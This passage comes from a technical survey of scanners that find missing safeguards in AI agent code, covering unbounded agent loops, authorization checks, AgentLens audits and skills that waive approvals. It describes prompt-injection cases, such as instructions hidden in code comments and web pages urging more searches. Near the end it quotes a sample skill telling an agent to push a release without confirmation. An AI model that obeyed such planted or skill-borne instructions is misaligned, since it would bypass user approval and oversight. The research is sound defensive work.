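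### Operations hidden behind a framework

A scanner can also misclassify a call when the framework makes its connection to the agent hard to detect. In the image example, the `@tool` label made the connection obvious. In other frameworks, developers register a function in a separate list, wrap it in an object or attach it to an agent when the program starts. A scanner without rules for the framework will treat such a function as ordinary code.

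*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) presents AgentSecGraph, a scanner that uses adapters to handle the different conventions of agent frameworks. Each adapter translates the conventions of one framework, such as LangChain, AutoGen or the OpenAI Agents SDK, into a common record of which functions are tools and which of their inputs the agent supplies. A developer can support another framework by adding an adapter, without changing the rest of the analysis.

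Like Agent Audit, AgentSecGraph starts from a fixed list of dangerous operations. It works backward from each one to check whether an agent-supplied value could influence it, then records any possible guard nearby. Cui illustrates the benefit with three tools that contain the same command. In the first, the agent's input reaches the command. In the second, the code replaces that input with a fixed value first. In the third, the input reaches the command, but the code also has an allow list. A search for the command alone would report three identical findings.

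Cui ran AgentSecGraph on 67 projects and found 23,866 sensitive operations in 51 minutes on a laptop. It traced a possible influence from an input to 41.2% of them and found a possible guard for 12.9%. The guard rate ranged from 51.3% for file deletions to 1.4% for calls to external tools. Cui warns that these figures describe the analyzer and the sample and don't show how many operations are vulnerable.

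With its adapters, AgentSecGraph found framework-specific evidence for only 749 operations, or 3.1%. Many of the others may have nothing to do with an agent's tools. But a tool often calls a helper function that performs the dangerous operation, and AgentSecGraph, like Agent Audit, mostly traces data locally. An adapter can therefore identify a tool correctly while the analysis misses its connection to an operation two function calls away.

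To find out what such operations do in practice, Cui reproduced 22 sensitive behaviors from 13 projects under controlled conditions. One was a confirmed vulnerability and another was awaiting disclosure to the developers. In the other 20, protections or limits on use kept the behavior from counting as a vulnerability. Cui didn't choose the cases at random, so they can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate for AgentSecGraph or any other scanner.

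## IAL-Scan: finding agent loops without a stopping limit

The scanners in the previous section gave different counts largely because they used different definitions of a guard. A stopping limit is easier to define because ordinary code either caps how many times an agent can repeat an expensive step or doesn't, whatever the company's policy on approvals. In July 2026 Hou and colleagues described IAL-Scan, which looks only for missing stopping limits. They ran it on 6,549 open-source agent projects and confirmed 68 cases in 47 of them.

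### Loops that only the model can end

Agents normally loop, because each tool result goes back to the model for another round. Sample code from Kimi, the developer platform of the Chinese company Moonshot, uses a loop because its model typically makes several tool calls, such as one to search the web and another to read the pages it found.

An infinite agentic loop is a repeating path through model calls, tools or other agents with no effective limit. It doesn't have to run forever, and most runs probably end after a few rounds. But whether it stops depends on something the developer doesn't control, such as the model's next reply, a tool's result or an error from a remote service.

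Even if models nearly always stop, the average run is a poor guide to the worst one, because the rounds in a run aren't independent. If they were, and a model asked for another tool call half the time, only about one run in a million would go beyond 20 rounds. But a tool that has just failed will often fail again, and a web page can contain planted instructions to keep searching.

*λ_A* (Liu, 2026) translates agent configurations into a small formal language and proves that an agent with a cap of n steps stops within n rounds, whatever the model outputs. This holds because each round lowers the cap by one, and the loop returns when the cap reaches zero. The proof assumes that every model call and tool call finishes, so a tool that hangs needs its own time limit.

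The definition also means that the scanner only has to look for a limit and check whether it applies to the loop, although it will sometimes get this wrong. It doesn't have to determine whether the loop will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every program.

### A web search that can repeat without limit

Hou and colleagues illustrate the problem with bisheng, an open-source platform for building business AI applications. It had about 12,100 GitHub stars in November 2026, according to Star History's *dataelement/bisheng*. Part of bisheng lets a Moonshot model search the web. In simplified form, the code works like this:

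```
reason = None
while reason is None or reason == "tool_calls":
    reply = model.generate(messages)
    reason = reply.finish_reason
    if reason == "tool_calls":
        messages.append(reply)
        for call in reply.tool_calls:
            messages.append(result_of(call))
return reply
```

Each reply comes with a label called `finish_reason`. If the model has requested a search, the label is `tool_calls`, and the code adds the request and its result to the message history, then sends the longer history back to the model. This repeats each time the model requests another search. The loop ends when a finished answer arrives with a different label, so whether it ends depends entirely on the model's output.

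Sample code from Kimi has the same loop condition and no counter, so a developer who copies it also ends up with a loop that has no limit. The sample also shows how costs build up. Moonshot runs the search on its own servers, charges a fee for it and adds the results to the conversation. In the published example, one search adds 13,046 tokens, the word fragments that models read and providers charge for.

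If every search added that much and the results stayed in the conversation, the model would read about 715,000 tokens over ten searches, because each request would include all the earlier results. Moonshot's K3 model can take in about a million tokens at once, so a loop with no set limit would run until it failed, after roughly 76 searches and 38 million tokens.

A firm limit takes a few lines at the top of the loop:

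```
rounds = 0
while reason is None or reason == "tool_calls":
    if rounds == 10:
        stop with an error
    rounds = rounds + 1
    reply = model.generate(messages)
    ...
```

The model can't change `rounds`, so it can't extend its own run. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, also checks its limits at the start of each round, so tools requested in the previous round can finish and the agent can resume from the message history. The loop described in OpenAI's *Running agents* has a similar cap, `max_turns`, and raises an error when the agent exceeds it.

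Ten rounds can still include more than ten searches, because one reply may request several. Each round also uses more tokens as the history grows. A cap on rounds therefore works better alongside a cap on tokens, which Strands Agents also offers.

### From source code to a graph of loops

Many agent loops are harder to find than a `while` loop because they don't look like loops in the code. In LangChain's LangGraph framework, developers build a workflow by connecting steps, called nodes, with edges. An edge that leads back to an earlier node creates a loop. In AutoGen, agents take turns in a group chat. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, one agent can hand a task to another, which may hand it back.

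IAL-Scan first translates such code into a common representation. The representation records model calls, tool calls, changes to stored data, exits and limits, whatever each framework names them. IAL-Scan covers these three frameworks and LangChain, CrewAI, LlamaIndex, Google ADK and Semantic Kernel. When it can't determine where a call leads, it marks the destination as unresolved.

IAL-Scan builds a graph from this record. For bisheng, the loop, the model call and the line that extends the message history are each a node. The edges show that the loop leads to the other two nodes, that it can repeat, and that it exits when its condition becomes false. IAL-Scan marks this exit as dependent on the model and doesn't count it as a limit.

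IAL-Scan next finds everything that can repeat by searching for strongly connected components, groups of nodes where every node can be reached from every other. A single node with an edge back to itself also counts. The search ignores exits and limits because they affect only when repetition ends. IAL-Scan keeps a group if the agent can reach it and it repeats an agent's actions, a costly call or an operation that makes stored data grow. It drops familiar harmless loops, such as those that read a file or page through search results.

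For each remaining group, IAL-Scan identifies what controls whether the loop continues, such as a fixed condition, the model or a tool. It then checks whether a limit covers the repeating path. Verified limits, framework defaults and limits whose values come from configuration settings all count, but missing, weak, disabled or bypassed limits don't. Accepting configuration settings avoids false alarms but could hide a gap in an installation where nobody sets the value.

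An AI model then reviews ambiguous cases. For each one, it receives a short extract containing the loop, its conditions and any possible limits, and it can only suggest reasons to discard the case. IAL-Scan accepts a reason only if the extract supports it and the earlier analysis doesn't contradict it.

### A limit nearby and a limit on this loop

A project can contain a limit that has no effect on the loop in question. Suppose that one agent writes a report and another reviews it:

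```
while not reviewer.accepts(report):
    report = writer.run(task, max_turns=10)
```

A search for `max_turns` would find a limit here, and that limit does stop each run of the writer after ten turns. But if the reviewer never accepts the report, the outer loop keeps restarting the writer, with ten new turns each time. IAL-Scan counts a limit on an inner agent as coverage only if it also constrains the outer loop. The counters in Strands Agents also apply to a single call to the agent and don't add up across repeated calls.

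Limits on individual steps can also fail to stop a loop. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) studies workflows in which a failed step can send work back to an earlier, finished step. Each return restores the attempts that the steps had used up. If every step has its own allowance of returns, two steps can send work back and forth forever without either allowance running out. A single allowance for the whole workflow prevents this. With at most R returns in total, the number of attempts can't exceed (R + 1) times the sum of the steps' attempt limits. For example, two steps limited to three attempts each, with two returns in total, can make at most 18 attempts.

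A declared limit can also go unenforced. When Bhardwaj and colleagues checked their own work, they found six unenforced limits that they had declared in a visible place.

One loop that Hou and colleagues confirmed is in an NVIDIA example project for building virtual assistants. If the model returns an empty reply, the code adds a message asking for "a real output" and tries again, with no cap on retries. The function is written like a LangGraph node, and LangGraph limits the number of steps in a workflow by default, as LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* explains. But repetitions inside one node wouldn't count as steps.

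*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that instead checks whether every reachable step of a workflow has some path to an exit. The bisheng loop has no limit, but it would pass this check because the model can end it by answering. The check would flag an example from LangChain in which two nodes lead only to each other, although LangGraph's default limit would stop that loop.

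### What IAL-Scan found

Hou and colleagues collected Python projects that had at least one GitHub star and used one of the eight frameworks. They left out tutorials and the frameworks themselves, keeping only working applications. The remaining 6,549 projects contained 33.4 million lines of code.

IAL-Scan reported 74 findings. Two of the researchers read each one independently, agreed on 94.6% of them, and settled the rest by discussion. They confirmed 68, for a precision of 91.9%. A confirmed finding is a repeating path in the code with no firm limit on it. Confirmation doesn't mean that anyone observed an agent running out of control.

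The most common pattern, with 17 cases, was retrying after an error. In a project called LiteRAG, for example, the code requests a plan from a model until it receives one it can parse. It ignores parsing errors and has no cap on attempts, so if the model keeps making the same formatting mistake, the code will keep sending the same request. Another 16 cases involved repeated tool calls, and 14 involved conversations between agents with no limit on turns.

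The likely harm is mostly financial. Hou and colleagues judged that 65 of the 68 loops could run up model charges and tie up the model service. They judged that 19 could overfill the model's context and five could use up an outside tool's request allowance.

All six false alarms were real loops whose limits took a form that IAL-Scan did not recognize. Two projects kept their counters outside the body of the loop. Another relied on a framework's default of three rounds, and another combined a retry allowance with time limits. Liu had a similar problem with a tool that read only configuration files. Of 50 warnings that Liu checked by hand, 23 were false because the item reported missing was in the project's Python code or environment settings. When the tool also read the Python code, it correctly dismissed 22 of the 23.

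LangGraph accounts for 23 of the confirmed loops, more than any other framework, even though it has a default limit and IAL-Scan accepts such defaults. Some of these loops may be inside a single node, as in the NVIDIA project. The published totals don't separate those from loops that the default limit would eventually stop, which a developer might reasonably consider less serious.

### Loops that IAL-Scan may have missed

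Hou and colleagues compared IAL-Scan with two other uses of the same AI model, GPT-5.5, instead of measuring recall across the 6,549 projects. In the first, the coding agent Codex searched each project, and in the second, the model read Python files one at a time.

| | IAL-Scan | Codex | Model reading single files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 74 | 140 | 183 |
| Confirmed loops found, out of 68 | 68 | 50 | 23 |
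| Average tokens per project | 4,200 | 141,900 | 18,100 |
| Average time per project | 31 seconds | 116 seconds | 34 seconds |

IAL-Scan's score of 68 out of 68 is automatic because the list consists of its own confirmed findings. The researchers also reviewed the findings that the other two methods reported and IAL-Scan didn't, and identified seven more real loops. IAL-Scan found 68 of the combined 75, or about 91%. Codex found between 50 and 57, depending on how many of the seven it reported.

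Even the 91% is probably too high as an estimate of recall, because the comparison covered only the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan had already found a suspicious loop. Neither of the other methods searched the remaining 6,285 projects. If IAL-Scan fails to recognize an unusual kind of loop, the comparison left out every project with only that kind.

The test conditions also put the AI methods at a disadvantage. Each had three minutes per project, and Codex ran out of time or hit an error on 75 of the 264 projects. The model reading single files was given at most 80 files per project and 3,000 characters of each. IAL-Scan was cheaper and more precise under those restrictions, but the comparison didn't measure how many loops a coding agent would find with more time.

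### How much depends on the AI filter

IAL-Scan's high precision depends heavily on the AI review at the end. Before that step, it had 340 candidates, of which only 68, or one in five, were later confirmed as real loops. The model discarded 266 candidates and kept 74. Hou and colleagues describe manual checks of the 74 but not of the 266, so any real loops among the discarded candidates are counted as false alarms in the one-in-five figure.

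The rule-based part gave the same 340 candidates every time, but the filter's decisions varied. The researchers repeated the analysis with GPT-5.5 and also tried three other models on the same candidates:

| Filtering model | Findings kept | Confirmed loops among them | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, first run | 74 | 68 | 92% |
| GPT-5.5, second run | 73 | 64 | 88% |
| GPT-5.5, third run | 70 | 60 | 86% |
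| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 54 | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 131 | 47 | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 136 | 41 | 30% |

The main result comes from the best of the three GPT-5.5 runs. In the third run, the filter discarded eight loops that the researchers had confirmed. Developers can avoid such losses by switching the filter off, but they would then have to read about five candidates for each real loop.

This variation also makes it hard to measure the value of the check for limit coverage. When Hou and colleagues removed that check, IAL-Scan reported 70 findings, including 60 confirmed loops, the same as in the third run of the complete tool. The check had removed only 25 candidates, and the AI filter can also recognize limits. Removing the knowledge of frameworks raised the false alarms from 6 to 215, far more than chance variation would explain.

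### Narrow definitions and rare findings

Only 0.7% of the projects IAL-Scan checked had a confirmed loop. It reported one loop for every 88 projects, while Inkog's survey of 391 projects reported more than eight infinite loops per project, its most common finding. The samples differ, but a gap that large suggests the two scanners are counting different things. IAL-Scan counts a loop only if an agent can reach it, it contains a costly or growing operation, and no limit covers it.

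Liu shows how much one change of definition can affect the count within a single sample. An early rule flagged any agent configuration without a "terminate" tool, which a model uses to signal that it has finished. The rule flagged 483 of 835 configurations, but Liu estimated that about 82% of these were false alarms, because in 300 the framework had its own way of stopping the agent and another 95 had a cap on iterations. That left 88 configurations.

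The revised rule still differs from IAL-Scan's. Liu accepts some stopping conditions that depend on what the model writes, such as a phrase that closes a conversation in AutoGen. He treats a cap without a terminate tool as a minor fault because the cap cuts the agent off mid-task. Hou and colleagues treat the cap as the safeguard, and a terminate tool alone would leave the loop without a firm limit.

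A narrow definition makes each report more useful to a developer, who can check it by looking for one counter in one place. But it doesn't cover other safeguards, such as approvals. An agent capped at ten rounds can delete ten customers' records without approval, and IAL-Scan would correctly report no missing limit. To cover approvals, the approach would need an equally exact account of which actions require them, and many projects don't have one.

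## AgentLens: an AI auditor that reads the code and tests its suspicions

IAL-Scan can look for a counter because a loop either has one or doesn't. It is harder to write a rule in advance for whether an agent should be able to read a certain file or fetch a certain web page. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen et al., 2026) presents a tool that uses an AI model to look for many kinds of weakness, then runs the agent to see whether the suspected harm occurs. The tool confirmed 44 vulnerabilities in five widely used coding agents, including missing safeguards and other security flaws.

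### From a map of the agent to a test

AgentLens is meant for people who audit their own agent before releasing it, so it assumes access to the source code and a safe place to run the agent. It uses Claude Opus 4.6 and works in five steps:

1. It maps the agent's components, such as its tools, its memory and its connections to the model, and records how they call each other and pass data.
2. Claude Code searches the code for weaknesses with ten written procedures based on OWASP's list of risks for agents. Each procedure states which parts to read, which patterns to look for, which conditions must hold before a suspicion counts, and how to record it. AgentLens also searches public databases for flaws in similar components, leaving out reports about the versions under test.
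3. It attaches the suspected weaknesses to the map, along with the safeguards it finds in the agent's prompts, settings and code.
4. It traces paths from every place where outside text can enter, such as a user's message or an uploaded file, to dangerous operations, such as running a command.
5. For each path, a model writes a realistic task of up to five messages. AgentLens gives the task to the agent, with the agent's safeguards switched on, and checks whether a violation occurs.

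Before the audit, the researchers decided what would count as a violation for each type of vulnerability. Security experts then reviewed the results by hand.

In the earlier customer-deletion program, the map would include the chat window, `run_tool` and `delete_customer`, with `human_approves` attached to the route from the chat. A test could then show whether the approval step works. The nightly job might not be on any path, because AgentLens begins from places where outside text enters and a clock triggers the job. To include it, AgentLens would have to detect that the job reads text customers wrote, such as their names.

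To avoid repeating tests, AgentLens drops any path that lies completely within another one. If several paths share a start, an end and the same weaknesses, it keeps only one. An auditor with little time can test the remaining paths in order of

priority = 0.7 × V − 0.3 × L,

where V is the total severity of the weaknesses on a path and L is the path's length, each divided by the highest value among all the paths. For example, the path with the highest total severity scores 0.55 if it is half as long as the longest path. Longer paths score lower because a test has more steps at which to fail. Lv and colleagues tested every remaining path, so the formula didn't affect their results.

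### What AgentLens found in five coding agents

| Agent | Lines of code | Suspected weak points | Paths tested | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 38,246 | 60 | 19 | 8 | 51 |
| MetaGPT | 89,012 | 83 | 12 | 6 | 24 |
| Goose | 106,905 | 303 | 12 | 12 | 52 |
| Cline | 193,577 | 58 | 16 | 8 | 38 |
| Roo-Code | 385,891 | 31 | 11 | 10 | 35 |
| Total | 813,631 | 535 | 70 | 44 | 200 |

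Auditing an agent took about 40 minutes on average. AgentLens reports only the vulnerabilities it has confirmed, so the 63% ratio of confirmed vulnerabilities to paths doesn't measure its precision. A path without a confirmed vulnerability might be safe, or the test might have failed to trigger a real flaw within five messages.

AgentLens never tested most of the suspected weak points. Each path contained between 1 and 3.8 of them on average, depending on the agent, or about 143 across the 70 paths, counting any repeats. So at least 390 of the 535 were not on any tested path. Many of these are probably harmless because nothing from outside can reach them. But AgentLens will also skip a real gap if the map is missing the connection that leads to it.

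The number of suspected weak points per line of code also varied widely. Claude Code marked one for about every 350 lines in Goose and one for every 12,400 in Roo-Code. Lv and colleagues attribute Goose's high count to tools that accept outside values without enough checking. Roo-Code may be more carefully written, or Claude Code may have read a smaller share of Roo-Code's much larger codebase. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how many vulnerabilities remain undiscovered in the five agents.

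### Which vulnerabilities are missing safeguards

Twelve of the 44 vulnerabilities now have entries in CVE, a public catalog of security flaws, and Lv and colleagues describe only these in detail. Five of the 12 are missing safeguards:

- MetaGPT could read files outside its workspace, the folder it is supposed to stay in.
- Roo-Code could change files outside its workspace.
- MetaGPT could load and run program files from its workspace without a sandbox.
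- Aider could request a web address without checking whether it led to an internal network.
- Aider could save changes to a project without running the checks that the project requires first.

In six of the other seven flaws, untrusted text changes what the model does or writes. For example, instructions hidden in code comments can steer Roo-Code, and a bad coding standard can lead Aider or MetaGPT to write insecure database queries. A safeguard might limit the damage in some of these cases, but developers couldn't fix them by adding a single missing check. The seventh flaw is that Roo-Code's login process receives an authorization code over an unencrypted connection, which is unrelated to the agent's behavior.

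The official categories don't make this distinction. CVE lists six of the 12 as "code injection", including both MetaGPT's missing sandbox and the instructions hidden in comments. The 44 vulnerabilities therefore can't be counted as 44 missing safeguards, and the share among the 32 undisclosed ones could be higher or lower than five in 12.

Aider asks the user to confirm before it fetches a web page, but it doesn't check the destination. A user may not recognize an internal address when it appears as an ordinary link in a project's documentation. AgentLens found the missing check by tracing the address from the function that asks for confirmation to the function that makes the request.

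Running the agent proves that an action is possible, but someone still has to decide whether it should be forbidden. In the MetaGPT case, the user supplies the location of the file outside the workspace. This could expose other people's files on a shared server, but on the user's own laptop the agent might only be opening the user's file at their request.

### Twenty known vulnerabilities in OpenClaw

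To estimate recall, Lv and colleagues needed a list of flaws that someone else had found. They searched CVE for vulnerabilities in one version of OpenClaw and kept those that had clear consequences and could be reproduced on Linux. After they removed duplicates with the same cause, 20 remained.

AgentLens found 15 of the 20 flaws, a recall of 75%, and raised no false alarms. With so few cases, the 95% Wilson interval for recall runs from 53% to 89%. The list also favors a tool that confirms flaws by running the agent, because it includes only flaws that the researchers could reproduce. A missing log or approval step without an obvious consequence wouldn't have qualified.

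Claude Opus 4.6 alone found 0, 2 and 2 of the 20 flaws in three runs. Lv and colleagues included this test partly because the model's training data might have described these flaws. The low scores make it unlikely that the model could simply reproduce them from that data, though AgentLens's more specific questions might still have helped it reproduce some.

Fixed rules can reach a similar recall on OpenClaw, but with many more false alarms. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 446 published security advisories about OpenClaw. They wrote rules based on the 229 oldest and tested them on the 217 later ones. Their tool, ClawAudit, found 66.8% of the later flaws with rules for the scanner Semgrep and 75.1% with rules for CodeQL, a scanner that can trace data between functions. The scanners' standard rules found 21.7% and 13.8%, respectively.

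ClawAudit's test is much larger than AgentLens's and includes flaws that nobody has to trigger. But ClawAudit's rules come from OpenClaw's history, so they may work less well on another agent. When the researchers ran the rules on current code, the findings needed a lot of manual sorting. The researchers suggest adding a filter based on what the code means before anyone uses ClawAudit in production.

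### Which parts of AgentLens matter

Lv and colleagues also removed parts of AgentLens one at a time. They report the results for Aider and say that the other agents showed similar trends. All four reduced versions confirmed fewer vulnerabilities than the full tool:

- Without the suspected weaknesses, the tests often had no particular risk to aim at.
- Without the list of safeguards, the agent's filters and file restrictions stopped some tests early.
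- Without the map's paths, the model had to work out from the source code which steps would lead to a dangerous operation.
- Without a task spread over several messages, some operations never started because they depended on earlier steps.

The results varied little between runs. In five repetitions on Aider, AgentLens confirmed seven vulnerabilities four times and eight once, so the eight in the main results is the top of the range. With another model, GLM-5.2, it confirmed seven. But the researchers kept the same map and repeated only the writing and running of the tests. They did not repeat Claude Code's earlier search for weaknesses, which may vary more.

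### The comparison with AgentFuzz and Agent Audit

Lv and colleagues compared AgentLens with two other tools. AgentFuzz also runs the agent. It starts from a list of dangerous functions, traces the calls that lead to them, and generates messages meant to make the agent follow those calls. Agent Audit is a rule-based scanner, so it doesn't run anything. The researchers used all three tools on Aider and Langflow, a program for building AI applications, and checked the combined findings by hand.

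| | AgentLens | AgentFuzz | Agent Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed in Langflow | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Confirmed in Aider | 8 | 0 | 3 |

The researchers attribute AgentLens's lead to its use of several messages. AgentFuzz tries to trigger a flaw with one message, so it can miss a flaw that depends on earlier steps. In Aider, AgentFuzz found 171 chains of calls to 44 dangerous functions. After the researchers removed chains outside Aider's normal use and those without a meaningful way to attack, AgentFuzz generated 30 starting messages, and none reached its target. Agent Audit couldn't determine whether a suspicious line mattered when the agent ran. In Langflow, for example, it reported dummy keys in test files as exposed passwords.

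The comparison probably exaggerates AgentLens's advantage, for three reasons. AgentLens's developers set up and ran all three tools, and they acknowledge that the other tools' settings may have affected the results. AgentFuzz was designed for agents that people use through a web service, but Aider runs on the command line. Agent Audit also finishes in seconds, while an AgentLens audit takes most of an hour and relies on a large AI model.

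The scoring also favors tools that look for problems they can trigger. Agent Audit has rules that report a missing sandbox or missing authentication, but Zhang and colleagues, who built it, say that it doesn't test attacks on a running agent. If it correctly reported that a server had no sandbox, the finding wouldn't count in this comparison unless someone could show how an outsider would exploit it. A developer might still want to add the sandbox in case another safeguard fails.

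This matters most for safeguards that can be missing without any visible effect. If an agent keeps no log, every test can end without a violation, and the developer will learn about the gap only after an incident. A missing approval step can be just as hard to confirm, since an agent that deletes the right record without asking has done what its user wanted. The zero for Langflow therefore shows that Agent Audit found no exploitable flaws there, but doesn't show that every safeguard it reported missing was in place.

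The comparison also can't measure recall, since it only pools the three tools' findings. Such problems are common in this field. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 100 papers on AI agents that do security work and concluded that the papers' evaluation methods often can't be compared.

### Coding agents and missing authorization checks

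Only a few of AgentLens's published cases involve missing safeguards, so they are weak evidence of how well AI agents find missing checks. More evidence comes from ordinary web applications, which need authorization checks to confirm that a user may act on a particular record. If a developer forgets one, a logged-in customer may be able to read someone else's invoice by changing the number in the web address. As with an agent's approval step, the check may be in a different file from the action, and no fixed rule determines which records need one.

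In 2025, Semgrep, the company behind the scanner of the same name, tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on this problem, using a simple prompt and real open-source applications. According to Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex*, 13 of Claude Code's 59 reports of missing authorization (22%) were correct, compared with 2 of its 38 reports of SQL injection, where hostile input changes a database query. Codex did worse on authorization, with no correct reports out of 5 using one model and 2 out of 44 using another.

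Semgrep's *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* (2025) sorts Claude Code's reports by the location of the authorization check:

| Where the check is | Reports | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| There is none | 16 | 11 |
| In the same function or file | 6 | 3 |
| Spread over several files | 19 | 0 |
| In a framework or other code that runs automatically | 18 | 0 |

Claude Code did well when a check was completely absent. In one project, it noticed that the function `validate_project_access` contained only a comment about adding the check later. But all 37 reports in the last two rows were false alarms, mostly because Claude Code read the action without finding the check elsewhere in the code. The correct reports here add up to 14, one more than in the company's total.

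Studies from 2026 suggest that an agent's choice of what to read is a large part of the problem. In *ABSENTIA*, Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026) collected 30 published authorization flaws from 25 web applications. They asked an agent using MiniMax-2.5 to audit each application, and it found 3 of the 30 flaws. The agent could have taken 200 steps but used 59 on average, and in 24 of the 30 runs it stopped because it considered itself finished.

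ABSENTIA uses the same model but doesn't let it choose where to look. It first lists the application's endpoints, the addresses that accept requests, and a separate agent then examines each one. The agent writes down what the endpoint should guarantee, such as that only an invoice's owner can read it, and looks for the code that enforces this. It reports a finding if it can describe a request that would break the guarantee. ABSENTIA found 19 of the 30 flaws, while CodeQL and Semgrep's scanner found none. Nearly all of the improvement came from examining one endpoint at a time, since an agent that did only this found 18.

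The higher recall came with many more findings to read. The plain agent reported about six per application, and another AI model judged 74% of them correct. ABSENTIA reported 77 on average, and the same model judged 51% of them correct. A security researcher checked a sample by hand and judged 42% correct. An audit cost a median of $44, and as much as $316 for the largest application.

A stronger model doesn't necessarily improve coverage. Semgrep (2026) published a comparison in August 2026 on four projects with 275 locations that people had labeled flawed or safe. Anthropic's Claude Security, using its Mythos model, found 13.9% of the known flaws, and OpenAI's Codex Security found 11.3%. Semgrep's own product, which uses fixed rules to choose the code that an AI model reads, found 59.9%. Its precision was lower, at 57.5% compared with 80.1% for Claude Security. Semgrep was testing a product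 it sells, so the size of its lead deserves some caution, but Duarte and colleagues found much the same pattern without using Semgrep's product.

Coding agents do far better when told exactly where to look. In *Suspected Until Inspected*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) took 69 endpoints from before and after developers repaired an authorization flaw. They gave Claude Code and Codex, both using a DeepSeek model, the whole project and asked about one endpoint at a time. Claude Code flagged 91.9% of the flawed versions and 12.3% of the repaired ones, while Codex flagged 97.1% and 22.9%. The same model flagged only 46.7% of the flawed versions when it received just the endpoint's code and the functions that code calls, so being able to follow connections through the project helped a great deal.

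| Scanner | Where it looked | Known flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent (Duarte and colleagues) | Its own choice | 10% | 26% of reports |
| ABSENTIA (Duarte and colleagues) | Every endpoint it could list | 63% | 49% of reports |
| Claude Security (Semgrep) | Whole project | 13.9% | 19.9% of reports |
| Semgrep's product (Semgrep) | Code chosen with fixed rules | 59.9% | 42.5% of reports |
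| Claude Code (Yang and colleagues) | One named endpoint | 91.9% | 12.3% of repaired versions |
| Codex (Yang and colleagues) | One named endpoint | 97.1% | 22.9% of repaired versions |

The rows shouldn't be read as a ranking because they cover different projects and models. The last two rows also leave out the work of finding the endpoints. And a tool can flag the right endpoint but misunderstand the flaw. In a separate set of 41 flaws, Codex flagged 40 of the endpoints but pointed to the right place in the code for only 23.

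### How much the answers change between runs

When Semgrep repeated the same prompt on the same code in its 2025 tests, the reports only partly overlapped. Later tools are steadier but still vary. Duarte and colleagues ran ABSENTIA five times on each of eight smaller applications. A single run found 68% of the flaws on average. The five runs together found 75%, but only 50% of the flaws turned up in every run. In Semgrep's 2026 test, its product found 63 real flaws that Claude Security missed, and it found 40 of them in all three of its runs.

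Sometimes only the number of false alarms changes between runs. Yang and colleagues built a scanner called FLINT, in which an AI model describes each endpoint and an ordinary program checks the description against the code. When the model described the same 69 pairs of flawed and repaired endpoints a second time, FLINT flagged 61 flawed versions each time, but the number of repaired versions it flagged rose from 21 to 34. A developer can reduce false alarms by keeping only the findings on which two runs agree. In this case, that lowered both the share of flaws found and the share of false alarms by about four percentage points.

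### Confirming a finding by rereading or by running

Some scanners check a finding by having a model read the code again. Help Net Security's *AgentGG* describes an open-source scanner with more than 100 specialized agents and an optional second pass, in which a model labels each finding as confirmed, false, out of scope or uncertain. This takes less work than building a test environment, and it can be used for a missing log or approval step that no test would trigger. But the second model may repeat the first one's mistake.

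Yang and colleagues give an example of such a mistake from a business-intelligence program. Before deleting an access token, the program checks whether the user may delete it. But it fills in the user as the token's owner instead of looking up the real one, so everyone passes. A model given the relevant code reported no flaw, and when asked whether anything restricted the deletion, it cited this check. FLINT guards against this by rejecting a model's claim that a check exists unless an ordinary program can confirm that the check restricts the user's access.

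Claude Code and Codex, which could read the whole project, both found this flaw. Yang and colleagues also altered 31 repaired endpoints so that the check was still visible but no longer worked. Claude Code flagged 27 of them and Codex flagged 30, compared with 14 for the model given only the endpoint's code.

Duarte and colleagues tested how far an AI reviewer can be trusted by comparing its judgments of 73 findings with a person's. The two agreed on 85% of the findings, but disagreed about whether ABSENTIA's step of asking agents to describe a forbidden request made their reports more accurate. In this sample, the AI reviewer confirmed 43% of findings without that step and 50% with it, while the person confirmed 43% and 42%.

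Running the software gives a more definite answer where a test is possible. Yang and colleagues used FLINT on 57 popular web applications and confirmed 112 previously unknown flaws by exploiting each one on their own copy of the software. They created two ordinary accounts and tested whether one could reach the other's data. In 40 cases the program had no check, and in 41 it checked the wrong record. Violations are easy to recognize with two accounts because each has its own data. But a missing approval step in an agent often involves only one account, and testing for it would also require knowing which actions the owner wanted to approve.

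## Agent skills that tell agents not to ask for approval

The scanners described so far mostly look for checks that developers left out of the code. An agent can also skip an approval because a written instruction tells it to proceed without asking. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) searched for such instructions in 1.53 million skills, the reusable files that tell agents how to do particular tasks. They found them in about one skill in 17. Two security scanners for skills missed most of the examples the researchers tested them on.

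### How a skill reaches an agent

A skill is a folder containing a text file called `SKILL.md` and sometimes scripts or reference documents. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and agents from other companies, such as Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Cursor, now use it. According to Agent Skills' *Specification*, an agent loads a skill in stages. At start-up it loads only the name and description, which take about 100 tokens. If a task seems to match the description, it loads the whole `SKILL.md` file, and it opens the other files only when it needs them.

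The model then treats the text as instructions. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, Claude Code adds the text to the conversation once and keeps it there until the session ends. A sentence the skill's author meant for one step could therefore still influence the agent several tasks later.

A skill's author can list tools in the `allowed-tools` field at the top of the skill file, and Claude Code will run those tools without asking the user. This permission ends when the user sends the next message. Anthropic advises users to review a project's skills before trusting the project, because the field can give a skill broad access. Sanko and Tian analyzed only the instructions below the fields at the top of the file, so their counts leave out approvals waived through `allowed-tools`.

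An ordinary sentence in a skill can remove an approval step that exists only as an instruction, but not one that the harness enforces. It can also lead the agent to use a permission the user has already given. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who has chosen "always allow" for a shell command. If a skill later tells the agent to run that command, no prompt appears.

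### The same words under two headings

Sanko and Tian constructed an example skill for releasing a new version of a program. After two ordinary steps, it continues roughly like this:

```
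## Workflow
3. Push the tag without confirmation.
4. Run: npx -y release-it

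## Options
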